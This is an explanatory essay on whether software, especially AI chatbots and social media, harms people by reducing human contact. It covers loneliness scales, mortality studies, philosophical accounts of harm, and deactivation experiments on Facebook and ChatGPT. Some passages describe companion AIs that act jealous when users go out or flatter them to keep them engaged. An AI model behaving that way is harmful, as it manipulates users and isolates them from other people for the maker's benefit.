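# Social isolation and the replacement of human contact as harms of software design, and how to assess them

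## Isolation, loneliness and how they are measured

Software can reduce contact between people, and researchers and legislators have begun to treat that loss as a possible harm of product design. It can happen in three ways. In displacement, contact falls as a side effect of using software for something else, as when a student puts every homework question to a chatbot and no longer rings a classmate. In substitution, software takes a social role that a person would otherwise fill, such as friend or confidant. Institutional replacement is substitution that an organisation decides on, as when a bank closes its branch and leaves customers an app. Most of the recent evidence concerns chatbots, but the same concern applies to social media, care robots and self-service tills. Assessing it requires a few ideas from psychology and sociology that predate these products.

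### Being alone and feeling alone

Social isolation means having few relationships or little contact with other people, and an outsider could measure it by counting those relationships and contacts. Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, and only the person who feels it can report it. Chosen solitude is time alone that a person wants.

Isolation, loneliness and solitude can each occur without the other two. A widower whose friends have died may be isolated, seeing almost nobody, though he did not choose this and does not much mind it. A student in a crowded house may be lonely because she feels that nobody there knows her, even though she talks with people all day. Someone with a large family and plenty of friends may enjoy the solitude of a walk alone every Sunday without being isolated or lonely.

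Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health*, found a correlation of only 0.13 between loneliness and social isolation among some 400,000 British adults in UK Biobank, a long-running health study. Isolation therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variation in whether people often feel lonely. Crude measures (a yes-or-no question for loneliness, visits and household size for isolation) probably lower the correlation, but the two states are still distinct, and the distinction matters for judging software. A chatbot could comfort a lonely man while leaving him with fewer people to see, and researchers who asked only about his feelings would record an improvement.

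Social ties also differ in strength. Close ties are with the partner, relatives and friends a person confides in and could ask for help. Weak ties are with people such as a neighbour one greets, a shop assistant or a colleague from another floor. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, who popularised the term "weak ties" in the 1970s, judged a tie's strength by the time, emotion, confiding and favours it involves. He found that people often heard about new jobs through acquaintances they rarely saw. A self-service till removes an exchange with a cashier without affecting any friendships. Such losses are easy to miss, partly because the standard questionnaires barely detect them.

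### Questionnaires, diaries and prompts

The most common measure of loneliness is the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) Loneliness Scale. The current long form, which the psychologist Daniel Russell evaluated in *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996), has twenty questions with answers from 1 (never) to 4 (always). One question is how often respondents feel that people are "around you but not with you". For nine of the questions, such as how often there are people one can turn to, a higher answer indicates less loneliness. Under the PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol* for the scale, researchers reverse those answers before adding up the scores, so that "always" counts as 1. Totals run from 20 to 80. Russell found that people's scores correlated at 0.73 with their scores a year later. Loneliness is therefore fairly stable, and a trial of two or four weeks is unlikely to change it much.

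Large surveys often use a three-question version, which asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Each answer scores 1 to 3, so totals run from 3 to 9. In *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a Canadian study of ageing, researchers classed anyone scoring 5 or more as lonely. A person can reach 5 by answering "some of the time" twice and "hardly ever" once. Cut-offs vary between studies, so a reported percentage of lonely people is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. *Clinical relevance of loneliness in the treatment of depression*, a 2026 study protocol, gives "above 4" and "above 6" as the usual choices.

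The six-item *Lubben Social Network Scale* is a common short measure of isolation. Respondents report how many relatives they see or hear from at least monthly, how many they can talk to about private matters, and how many they could call on for help, then answer the same three questions about friends. Each answer scores 0 for none, 1 for one, 2 for two, 3 for three or four, 4 for five to eight, and 5 for nine or more, so totals range from 0 to 30. A total below 12 indicates a high risk of isolation. Someone who hears from two relatives and three friends each month, and could confide in one of each and call on one of each for help, scores 9.

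The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale is less objective than its numerical scores make it seem, because four of its questions depend on whether the respondent feels close to someone or at ease with them. The wording does not rule out counting a chatbot as a friend, and the scale omits brief contact with people such as cashiers. *Performance of an abbreviated version of the Lubben Social Network Scale* reports cut-points developed with older people living at home, so it is uncertain how well the cut-point of 12 suits a nineteen-year-old.

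Time-use diaries come closer to counting the time people spend with others. Respondents go through a whole day, recording when each activity began and ended, where they were and who was with them. Researchers then add up the minutes spent alone and in company. A diary can show that people spend an hour less with friends even if the number of friends has not changed. One day is a poor guide to one person's life, though it is adequate for the average of thousands of people. Diaries also miss very brief contact, such as half a minute of talk at a till.

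The last method is to send people short surveys several times a day, usually by phone, asking who they are with and how lonely they feel at that moment. Answers given on the spot do not depend on memory. They also let researchers test whether a person is lonelier on evenings after heavy use than on other evenings, which rules out fixed differences between people as an explanation. However, people in lively company may be the least likely to respond, which would skew the record towards time alone.

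### Effect sizes, and why trials count for more than surveys

Because these scales have different ranges, researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SD), the SD being the usual spread of scores in a group:

effect size = (average of the users − average of the comparison group) ÷ SD

If a loneliness scale has a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points, and people given a product end up two points above those without it, the effect is 0.2 SD. As a rule of thumb, the psychologist Jacob Cohen called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 SD moves the average person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile, and 0.5 SD to about the 69th.

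Small effects can still matter in a product with many users. If a fifth of a population scores above some cut-off for loneliness, a shift of 0.1 SD raises that share to about 23%, or about 30,000 more people for every million users. The same two-point difference is a larger effect in a group whose scores vary less, because the SD there is smaller.

An effect size describes a difference and does not explain it. Suppose the users of a companion app average 46 on the UCLA scale and non-users average 42. The gap has two parts:

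gap in the survey = effect of the app on its users + gap that would have existed anyway

The survey gives average scores of 46 for users and 42 for non-users, but not what users would have scored without the app. If they would have averaged 45, the app accounts for one point of the four-point difference, and the other three reflect the kind of people who install it. Researchers can adjust for factors they measured, such as age or earlier loneliness, but not for those they didn't ask about, such as a recent divorce.

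In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the product, so the two groups are alike on average in everything, including what no one measured. A difference larger than chance would produce must then come from the assignment. A trial can also assign people to stop using a product. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. But people drop out of trials, and volunteers may not resemble other users. Participants also know when they have given up an app, so some may report what they think the researchers hope to hear. Few trials last long enough to detect a friendship fading over years.

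### What is known about isolation and early death

Much of the concern about isolation rests on its link with mortality. The evidence for that link is observational, because nobody can randomise people to years without company. The best-known figures come from *Loneliness and Social Isolation as Risk Factors for Mortality* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and colleagues, 2015). It pooled 70 studies in which researchers recorded the social circumstances of 3.4 million participants in total, then followed them for an average of seven years. After adjustment for other risk factors, the likelihood of death was 26% higher for lonely people, 29% higher for isolated people and 32% higher for those living alone.

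These percentages are increases in odds, which overstate the change in risk when deaths are common. If 25 in 100 well-connected people died during follow-up, which is about the average in these studies, the 29% increase in odds would mean that roughly 30 in 100 isolated people died.

Later work has found some difference in the risk of death between the two states. Nakou, Dragioti and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone*, reviewed 86 studies of older adults and found death rates 14% higher with loneliness and 35% higher with isolation. They also found signs that studies with weak results on loneliness had gone unpublished, so the 14% may be too high.

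Isolated people may die earlier for reasons other than isolation itself, since illness keeps people at home and poverty can bring both isolation and bad health. In the 2015 analysis the link was clearly weaker once researchers had adjusted for such factors, and Holt-Lunstad and colleagues wrote that they "cannot confirm causality". Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social isolation and 59 common health conditions*, found a 28% higher death rate among isolated people in a sample of nearly 490,000. Habits such as smoking, drinking, sleep and exercise accounted statistically for between 32% and 59% of the link between isolation and the eight outcomes they examined this way. Smoking, for example, is part of the harm if isolation leads people to smoke, but a rival explanation if smokers were already more isolated.

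Some researchers use genetics as a substitute for random assignment. People inherit gene variants largely at random, so if isolation causes a disease, people with variants associated with isolation should get it more often. Ai and colleagues found little sign of this in the nine diseases they tested, and they did not test death. Hilliard and colleagues combined the genetic method with comparisons between siblings and ordinary statistical adjustment. All three methods suggested that loneliness worsens depression and wellbeing, with some evidence that poor mental health also causes loneliness. The genetic estimates for death were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

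The case for harm to mental health is therefore firmer, and even a proven effect on mortality would not carry over directly to software. The average age of participants in the 2015 analysis was 66, and only 9% of the studies had an average age under 50. An app that replaces one evening a week with friends for a twenty-year-old is a much milder exposure than years of seeing nobody. Researchers also disagree about whether small losses of contact are harmful. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues found no evidence of a threshold below which isolation is harmless. *Social isolation and loneliness and their association with all-cause mortality*, a Norwegian cohort study, concludes that there probably is one, and cites British data that put it at about one visit a month from friends or family. On the second view, the main concern is people who already have little contact.

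The 2015 paper also warned that, because isolation and loneliness are only weakly related, making isolated people feel less lonely may not reduce their risk if they remain isolated. This warning is relevant to chatbots, although the paper was not about them.

### The software, and how many people use it for company

Five kinds of product come into the question:

- companion apps, which are chatbots sold for friendship, romance or emotional support, such as Replika;
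- general assistants such as ChatGPT, built for tasks of every kind, which some people also use for company;
- therapeutic chatbots, which deliver a structured programme for a condition such as depression;
- social media and video feeds, which connect people and also fill their evenings;
- care robots and automated services, where an organisation makes the choice.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, reviewed 58 sources on the three kinds of chatbot. They found the strongest evidence of benefit for therapeutic chatbots, in the form of a short-term reduction in symptoms, and caution against attributing this benefit to companion apps.

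Most people who turn to AI for company use a general-purpose assistant. Before a month-long trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. Over the previous twelve months, a third had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support. The share who did so every week was 8%, and 4% did so every day. Of the third who had used AI in this way, 68% had used a general-purpose product and 5% one designed for companionship. The share is much smaller when measured by messages. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. The two results are compatible, since someone who seeks comfort from a chatbot twice a year counts towards the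 third of adults but adds almost nothing to the 1.9% of messages.

In November, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so at least three quarters of the companion users must have had one too. Opinions of AI friends varied widely by country, with almost half of the Australians who had one rating the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to it, whether the AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both.

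## When the loss of human contact is a harm caused by design

Even a proven fall in contact need not be a harm. A woman who blocks a violent brother on her phone sees less of her family and is better off for it. To charge a loss of contact to the design of a product, a critic has to defend four premises:

1. The software lowers people's contact with one another.
2. That contact gave them something that the software does not.
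3. Benefits do not outweigh the loss, and the people who bear it have not freely accepted it.
4. A different design would have avoided it.

Anyone who accepts all four should conclude that the product harms people and that its makers could have prevented the harm. Someone who doubts that any other design would have helped can still object, but only to the product being sold at all.

### Compared with what?

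The obvious objection to the first premise is that many users were isolated already and would have seen few people anyway. Philosophers use the same kind of comparison to define harm. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, put the test in symbols:

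u(o) < u(o′)

Here o is what happened, o′ is what would have happened without the event, and u is how good each outcome is for her.

With software, "otherwise" can mean two things. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, compare an AI companion both with a world that lacks it and with a world in which its makers designed it more responsibly. The two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose that Marta has friends nearby and Owen has nobody, and that a redesigned app would nudge both of them towards other people:

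| Hours a week with other people | No app | The app as sold | A redesigned app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Owen | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Marta has lost human contact compared with both having no app and having the redesigned app. Owen has lost none compared with having no app, but he has two hours less contact than the redesigned app would have given him. It is unclear whether the company harmed him or only failed to help him.

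Beckers and colleagues illustrate the same puzzle with Batman, who thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by the simple comparison Batman's decision harmed him, which seems wrong. They therefore add a default level of well-being and count an outcome as harmful only if it falls below that level. The default depends on what people can reasonably expect. Waiters can expect tips in the United States but not in much of Europe, so a missing tip puts an American waiter below his default. If the default for Owen is the life he had before he installed the app, the app has not harmed him. If the company advertised it as a way to meet people, he could expect more, and his complaint is stronger. Beckers and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing the default, so part of the dispute over Owen is a moral question that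 measurement cannot settle.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action where Beckers and colleagues use a default level. This is risky here because, if the default action is whatever the industry normally does, a company that copies its competitors' most isolating features harms nobody by definition.

The comparative account has a better-known difficulty, called preemption. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before he is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. The heart attack left him no worse off than he would otherwise have been, so on the simple comparison it did him no harm. Software produces the same pattern. A student spends Thursday evening with a chatbot instead of going to a friend's house, but without the chatbot he would have watched videos until midnight. On Friday he watches videos, but would otherwise have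 used the chatbot. Each company can truthfully say that its product made no difference to whether he went out. By this reasoning, neither product harmed him, even though he has stopped going out.

Beckers and colleagues propose holding some of the actual facts fixed. The student watched no videos on Thursday. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the chatbot, he goes to his friend's house, so the chatbot did cause the loss. Immerman defends a different solution in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, and other philosophers argue that no solution so far has worked.

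The problem also affects how to interpret experiments. A deactivation experiment makes the simple comparison by removing one product and measuring what changes. If participants fill the free time with another app, the experiment will show no gain in human contact, even if the first app had been keeping them at home. The result would still correctly indicate that redesigning one product would achieve little unless the others changed too.

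### What people lose

Suppose Daniel talks to a companion app most evenings for a year. His score on the UCLA loneliness scale falls from 48 to 42, but he now sees his friends once a month instead of every week. Whether he is worse off depends on what makes a life go well.

Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant feelings count, so Daniel is better off unless the change makes him miserable later. On a preference theory, he has what he wants if that is an evening's conversation, but not if he wants somebody to care how he is, even when he feels that somebody does. Others hold that friendship is good in itself, in which case Daniel has lost something whether or not he misses it.

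Sparrow and Brown (2026) argue in *Against Imaginary Friends* that feeling good is not enough, because if it were, doctors could treat isolation with drugs alone. They say a good life also includes love, friendship and recognition from one's community, which a machine without feelings cannot give. Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that a person cannot be a friend to a chatbot either, because it has no good of its own for the person to care about. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) lists features of human relationships that chatbots lack, including mutual disclosure, a long shared history and sacrifice for the other's sake.

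In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, Helton (2026) argues that someone who bonds with a chatbot as a friend is trying to exercise the capacity for friendship and must fail, much as a sincere student of a pseudo-science tries to gain knowledge and cannot. Helton considers this failure bad in itself, even if the person keeps all their other friends, but accepts that relief from loneliness may sometimes outweigh it.

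Philosophers often test such views with the experience machine, a thought experiment Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine would give anyone who plugs in whatever experiences they like, and most people's first reaction is to refuse. Nozick inferred that people care about more than how life feels from the inside. If he was right, we can't tell from Daniel's lower loneliness score alone whether he is better off.

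Critics have strongly disputed the inference. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, attributed the refusal to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has. He reversed the story by asking people whether they would unplug if their present life were a simulation, and his later chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) again treats the reversed case as evidence of bias. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, found the critics' own scenarios biased as well. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists other possible reasons for the refusal, including that people cannot bring themselves to abandon those they love.

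Some of these criticisms are weaker in Daniel's case. Reluctance to abandon loved ones is a distraction in a thought experiment about pleasure, but it is relevant to Daniel, who really is seeing less of his friends. Status quo bias may lead an outsider to overrate Daniel's old life, but after a year with the app it may also lead Daniel to overrate his new one, so his contentment is weak evidence too.

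The second premise can be defended without Nozick, because some of what people give each other contributes to well-being on any theory of it. Sparrow and Brown mention help with weeding a garden or getting out of a car, and point out that isolated people have fewer others around to urge them to see a doctor. A hedonist can also worry about long-term effects. *Re-Examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions* warns that instant gratification from an app such as Replika may keep users from dealing with hardship in ways that would serve them better.

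A more awkward objection is that a chatbot may be better company than many of the people its user knows. Many academics find this idea credulous or cold-hearted, as Bloom (2025) observed in *AI is about to solve loneliness. That's a problem*, but their reaction is not an argument against it. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) argue in *Against frictionless AI* that real friends disagree, disappoint and ask for things at inconvenient times, and in doing so show people where they have gone wrong. An unpleasant evening with a friend can therefore be worth more than a pleasant one with a chatbot. This is true only of decent friends, and Sparrow and Brown themselves accept that a person may be better off isolated than with an abuser. The claim that losing human contact is a harm therefore has to be argued for the particular contact that someone loses.

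### The friend who gets fewer calls

In *A fake friend AI companions are exactly that*, Tan (2025) recalls that people used to ring a friend for a recipe and now look it up. The cook still gets the recipe, but the friend misses a call and had no say in the change. Sparrow and Brown expect companion apps to have a similar effect. A user who feels less lonely has less reason to seek people out, so people who never use the apps may become more isolated too.

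Someone who uses an app instead of phoning friends does not seem to wrong them, since nobody is entitled to a phone call. Friends also phone less often when they marry or change jobs, and it would be odd to call that a harm. That defence is harder to make when everybody chooses the app. Each person saves ten minutes by not phoning, but also stops receiving calls. They might all prefer the old arrangement, yet none of them can restore it alone, because deleting the app does not make anyone else phone.

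Such losses are also hard to detect. If researchers randomly assign a product to individuals scattered across a country, the people without it still have friends who use it. Contact may have fallen in both groups, and comparing them will not reveal the decline they share.

### Free choice and paternalism

Adults may spend their evenings as they like, and restricting a product for its users' own good is paternalistic. The charge of paternalism is hardest to answer for those who, like Helton, think friendship is valuable even to people who do not value it. In a comment on Helton's essay, Luke Roelofs compared the chatbot user to someone who ties his own legs together, who stops himself from walking but does nothing wrong. Likewise, a woman who knows that a chatbot cannot be her friend, but talks to it as if it were one because this eases her loneliness, gets what she wanted.

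Roelofs's comparison depends on her knowing what she is giving up. The man with his legs tied notices at once that he can't walk. A user decides only how to spend tonight, without ever deciding whether to let a friendship fade over five years. Zohar and colleagues add that loneliness is a signal, like hunger, that something needs attention, and that it pushes people to accept an invitation or ring an old friend. A companion that soothes loneliness also removes this signal to seek out other people.

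People can also want something now and wish that they didn't. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one but also wants to quit. A company may profit from satisfying the immediate desire at the expense of the considered one. *LLM friends are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness* argues that chatbot "friends" undermine their users' interests while advancing those of the company that makes them. Users may still have chosen well despite this conflict of interest, but their choice counts for less if the company tuned the product to obtain it.

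This does not justify overruling adults who understand what they are giving up and accept it, but it does support measures that help people act on their considered wishes, such as time limits they set for themselves. Measures to protect the friend who gets fewer calls are not paternalistic, because they protect someone other than the person choosing. But if the friend has no right to the calls, her loss can justify only mild measures.

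### Whether another design would have helped

Sparrow and Brown doubt that a companion could be engaging enough to relieve loneliness without also competing with real people. If no design can avoid this, the design is not to blame for the lost contact. But in the invented figures above, Marta loses three hours of human contact a week, and the redesigned app would give two of them back. The design is responsible for those two hours, while the third would be lost with any such product. Knox and colleagues describe an avoidable feature, a companion that acts jealous when its user goes out. A better companion would wish her a good evening with her friends, and it could comfort her just as well on other nights.

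Whether a design caused a harm depends largely on which alternatives it is compared with. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring its driver. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and concludes that it did its best. The driver points out that the car could also have alerted him in time, and concludes that it harmed him. Companies will likewise compare their app with no app, while critics will compare it with the best app they can imagine. The fairest comparison is with a design that was feasible at the time and would have kept most of the benefit. Sparrow and Brown doubt that companies will choose such designs, because the companies' income depends on use. That may explain why a harm persists, but the loss is still avoidable even if avoiding it would cost the company money.

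A sound moral argument may still fail in court. Knox and colleagues report that most US lawsuits against makers of video games and social media have failed. Some companies successfully argued that the plaintiffs already had obsessive tendencies or that the risks were too obvious to need a warning, defences that resemble the objections above. The law also offers little for purely emotional injury, such as depression in someone isolated by an app. The plaintiff would have to show that the company knowingly disregarded an obvious risk and behaved outrageously.

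### Four users

A housebound widow of 85 has outlived her friends and talks to a chatbot most afternoons. Her contact with people does not fall, because there is nobody for the chatbot to displace. Zohar and colleagues write that it would be cruel to deny her the technology. The older residents in *Smart Speaker–Based Applications to Support Social Connectedness in Older Adult Residents* thought a voice assistant might be "better than nothing" for the severely isolated, but insisted that people come first. The chatbot may not help her much. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, found no evidence that companion use made up for the lower well-being of people with little support offline. Still, the chatbot has not harmed her. That would change if her son visited less because he knew she had something to talk to, since she would then lose human contact through a decision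 she did not make.

A student who asks a chatbot for help instead of his flatmate would get his answer either way, but the two of them lose the conversation that might have followed. Neither accepted that loss, because neither noticed it. Still, it is not a harm caused by design. To prevent it, a general assistant would have to withhold answers or keep recommending a flatmate it has no information about, which would make it a worse tool for every other purpose. A university that sets more group work could probably do more for the two of them than the chatbot's designers could.

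The case for harm is much stronger when the user is a fifteen-year-old who has a chatbot for a girlfriend. Zohar and colleagues think corrective feedback matters more to an adolescent who is still learning to form relationships than to an old person. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius argues that a flattering chatbot that one can switch off at will does not prepare anyone for friendship with people. Paternalism is a weak objection when the user is a child, and a company could stop the chatbot from acting jealous or flattering users without removing the product. It remains uncertain whether the boy sees less of other people. Most teenagers have a close friend, so he probably has contact to lose, but a boy whose classmates shun him may lose very little. The fifteen-year-old may even be practising for a real relationship,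 a use that Helton expressly exempts from her criticism.

In a final case, a man of forty prefers his own company and would sooner discuss chess openings with a chatbot than join a club. He now sees even fewer people than before and is content. If friendship is good in itself, he is missing something, but he may decline a good that he understands, and there is no harm to blame on anyone. The main doubt is where his preference came from. Sparrow and Brown warn that companions may change what users expect of their friends, until real people seem unsatisfying. The choice is plainly his own if he has liked solitude since his schooldays, but it is much less clear that he freely accepted the loss if he came to prefer solitude after two years with a chatbot that never contradicted him.

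## Displacement: when using software takes the place of meeting people

The first premise of the case against a design is that the software reduces contact between people. Software can displace contact by taking up time people would have spent together, or by removing a reason for contact, as when someone asks the software a question they would have asked a colleague.

A day has 24 hours, so extra time on a screen has to come out of something else:

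extra time with software = time taken from sleep + work + television + chores + other people

Only the last term is a loss of contact. An hour of video clips that replaces an hour of television costs nobody any company.

Counting hours of use misses lost occasions for contact. A new employee who can't get a spreadsheet to work might once have asked someone at the next desk. If she asks a chatbot instead, she gets her answer in twenty seconds but misses a conversation that could have moved on to lunch. If time spent on software is what displaces contact, heavy users should lose the most. But if the harm comes from losing reasons to talk, she could miss three conversations a day by asking a chatbot three quick questions.

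The displacement hypothesis is that online activity crowds out time with people. *Social media use and social connectedness among adolescents in the United Kingdom* describes a second version, in which people talk online mostly to acquaintances, at the expense of close friends and family. *Online–Offline Social Interaction, Interpersonal Well-Being, and Age Cohort Resilience Among Chinese Adolescents* contrasts displacement with the stimulation hypothesis, which predicts that talking online strengthens existing friendships. According to the compensation hypothesis, online contact adds to offline contact and may lead some people to more of it. For example, a shy boy who finds typing easier than talking might get his first invitation to meet in person through an online chat. An AI assistant that finishes a report by four o'clock could also leave its user free to see friends.

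Each hypothesis could be right about some people. An average effect near zero therefore does not show that nobody loses contact.

### The internet paradox

In the mid-1990s most American homes were still offline, so researchers could study families as they first used the internet. In *Internet paradox*, Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998) followed 169 people in 73 households through their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with family at home. Their social circles shrank, and they grew lonelier and more depressed. The paradox was that they had used the internet largely to communicate. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues later called these effects "small but reliable" in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*. But the 1998 study compared heavier users with lighter ones and did not randomly assign people to either group.

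The same team soon revised the finding. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) reports that the negative effects had dissipated when the researchers followed up with 208 of the original respondents after three years. In a second sample of 406 people who had just bought a computer or a television, internet use generally went with more communication and better well-being. A likely reason is that many more of their friends and relatives were online by then. However, extraverts and people with plenty of support did better the more they used the internet, while introverts and people with little support did worse.

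Norman Nie, a political scientist at Stanford, kept arguing that internet use displaces time with other people. He and two colleagues collected time diaries and described a "hydraulic" pattern in *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability* (Nie, Hillygus and Erbring, 2008). People who used the internet at home spent less time with friends and family, while people who used it at work spent less time with colleagues but hardly any less with their families. Weekend use was associated with a larger drop in family time than weekday use. Nie's group also surveyed 4,839 American adults in 2004. According to ClickZ's *Internet Edges Out Family Time More Than TV Time*, each hour online was associated with 23.5 fewer minutes with family and 10 fewer minutes of television.

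The diaries are good evidence that more time online goes with less time with family on the same day, but they can't show which causes the other. For example, a man whose wife and children are away for the weekend has fewer people to talk to and more time to go online. About nine in ten users told Pew Research Center that being online had not affected their time with friends or family. That isn't strong evidence, because few people can say how they would have spent their time without the internet.

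### Social media and the long decline in time together

People in several rich countries spend less time together than they used to. Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, plotted official time-use data for the United States, Britain and Australia from 1995 to 2021. Face-to-face time fell at a similar rate in all three, and the fall began well before social media (University of Kansas, *In-person socialization down, but social media isn't to blame, researcher says*, 2022). Hall thinks work and commuting compete most with face-to-face time. When the pandemic freed people from commuting, they spent the time working.

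A decline that predates social media must have started for another reason. Social media could still have prolonged it, since nobody knows how the trend would have continued without Facebook. Hall and Liu (2022), in *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being*, point out that a trend in a population need not describe any individual in it. Social media use may rise while time together falls, even if the heaviest users are not the people who stopped going out. Hall and Liu found very little direct or causal evidence of displacement, and concluded that social media mostly replaces other media.

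Studies that follow the same people for years avoid this problem. Steinsbekk, Bjørklund and colleagues (2024), in *The new social landscape*, interviewed 812 Norwegian children every two years from age 10 to 18 and compared each child with their own average. When children used social media more than was usual for them, they tended to spend more time with friends in person two years later. This contradicts displacement and fits compensation or stimulation. But the main measure of use was how often children liked, commented and posted. These are sociable activities, so a teenager who watched videos alone for four hours and never commented would have scored close to zero. In addition, when the researchers estimated each two-year step separately, the link was clear only between ages 12 and 14.

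Hall (2024), in *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being*, writes that people who give up social media mostly spend the time browsing the web, working and doing housework. In some studies, they had less contact with acquaintances on the days they abstained, and made fewer calls and sent fewer texts. Hall's conclusion may not apply to people who live together. *Social Media Use and the Quality of Family Relationships* accepts that there has been limited support for displacement as an explanation of individual well-being, but argues that it still matters within families, where the attention a parent gives to a phone directly reduces the attention they give to a child.

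### Taking Facebook away

Deactivation experiments give a more direct answer, because they free up a known amount of time and researchers can ask how people use it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) ran such an experiment around the 2018 US midterm election. They recruited 2,743 Facebook users and kept the 61% who would give up the site for four weeks for less than $102. They then randomly chose which of these users to pay to do so.

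Deactivation freed about an hour a day. Participants said they spent more time with friends and family (0.16 SD) and more time watching television alone (0.17 SD). They went out to dinner and visited their parents a little more often. Yet they did not name more friends they had met in the past week, and an index combining all the measures of social interaction showed no reliable change. Perhaps they saw the same people for longer. The measure of time was also rough, because participants reported only whether they had spent more or less time with friends and family than usual, not how many hours.

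This trial also shows that surveys can overstate Facebook's effect on well-being. Before the experiment, the gap in well-being between heavier and lighter users among the same participants implied that giving up Facebook would improve well-being by 0.23 standard deviations. The measured improvement was 0.09. The survey estimate may be larger because unhappy people use Facebook more.

Two years later some of the same researchers, now working with Meta, ran a much larger trial before the presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, who gave up the product for either six weeks or one. More than a quarter let the researchers track their phones, so for the first time the answer did not depend on memory:

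| Minutes a day | Facebook group | Instagram group |
|---|---|---|
| Less time on the product they gave up | 37 | 20 |
| Less time on all phone apps together | 9 | no reliable change |

About three quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. If the Facebook group had spent the remaining nine minutes a day entirely with people, they would have gained about an hour of company a week, but some of that time must have gone to television, sleep or a laptop. Mood improved by 0.06 standard deviations in the Facebook group and 0.04 in the Instagram group. The researchers think the improvement came mostly from a change in what people looked at, since their phone use did not fall much.

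Two things would hide any displacement in these trials. Participants could immediately replace one feed with another, which is the problem of preemption in practice. Facebook also brings people together, so someone who deactivates it gains an hour but may miss an invitation to a birthday party.

### Taking ChatGPT away

A general assistant doesn't deliver invitations, so if it reduces contact, it probably does so by answering questions that people would otherwise have asked each other. Most such exchanges are short, but they can still matter. In *Is efficiency overrated?* (2014), which Zhao and colleagues cite, the psychologists Gillian Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn asked some customers at a coffee shop to chat with the barista and others to get their coffee as efficiently as possible. Those who chatted left in a better mood and felt a stronger sense of belonging. The experiment measured feelings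 a few minutes later, so it doesn't show whether years of such chats make anyone less lonely.

In most earlier trials, researchers gave people a chatbot and observed the effects. From May to July 2026, Zhao and colleagues instead took one away from people who already relied on it. The team included Robert Kraut, who had led the internet paradox studies nearly thirty years earlier. They recruited American ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to go without any AI assistant for fourteen days and 319 to go without for one day. Both groups gave up AI so that their expectations would differ less.

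A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants, and the researchers checked each participant's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent use, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected involved relationships or personal reflection, so the participants were not looking for a companion.

The table gives the effect of the two weeks without AI, compared with the one-day group. An effect is reliable here if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty.

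| Outcome | Effect (SD) | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | yes |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | yes |
| Frequency of meeting people in person | +0.18 | yes |
| Daily number of social interactions | +0.15 | yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | yes |
| Satisfaction with social life | +0.14 | no |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | no |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | no |

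Mood and general well-being did not reliably change. The effect on loneliness, 0.10 SD, is small and would move the average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. But participants had given up a tool for writing emails and looking things up, and few people would have expected that to affect loneliness at all.

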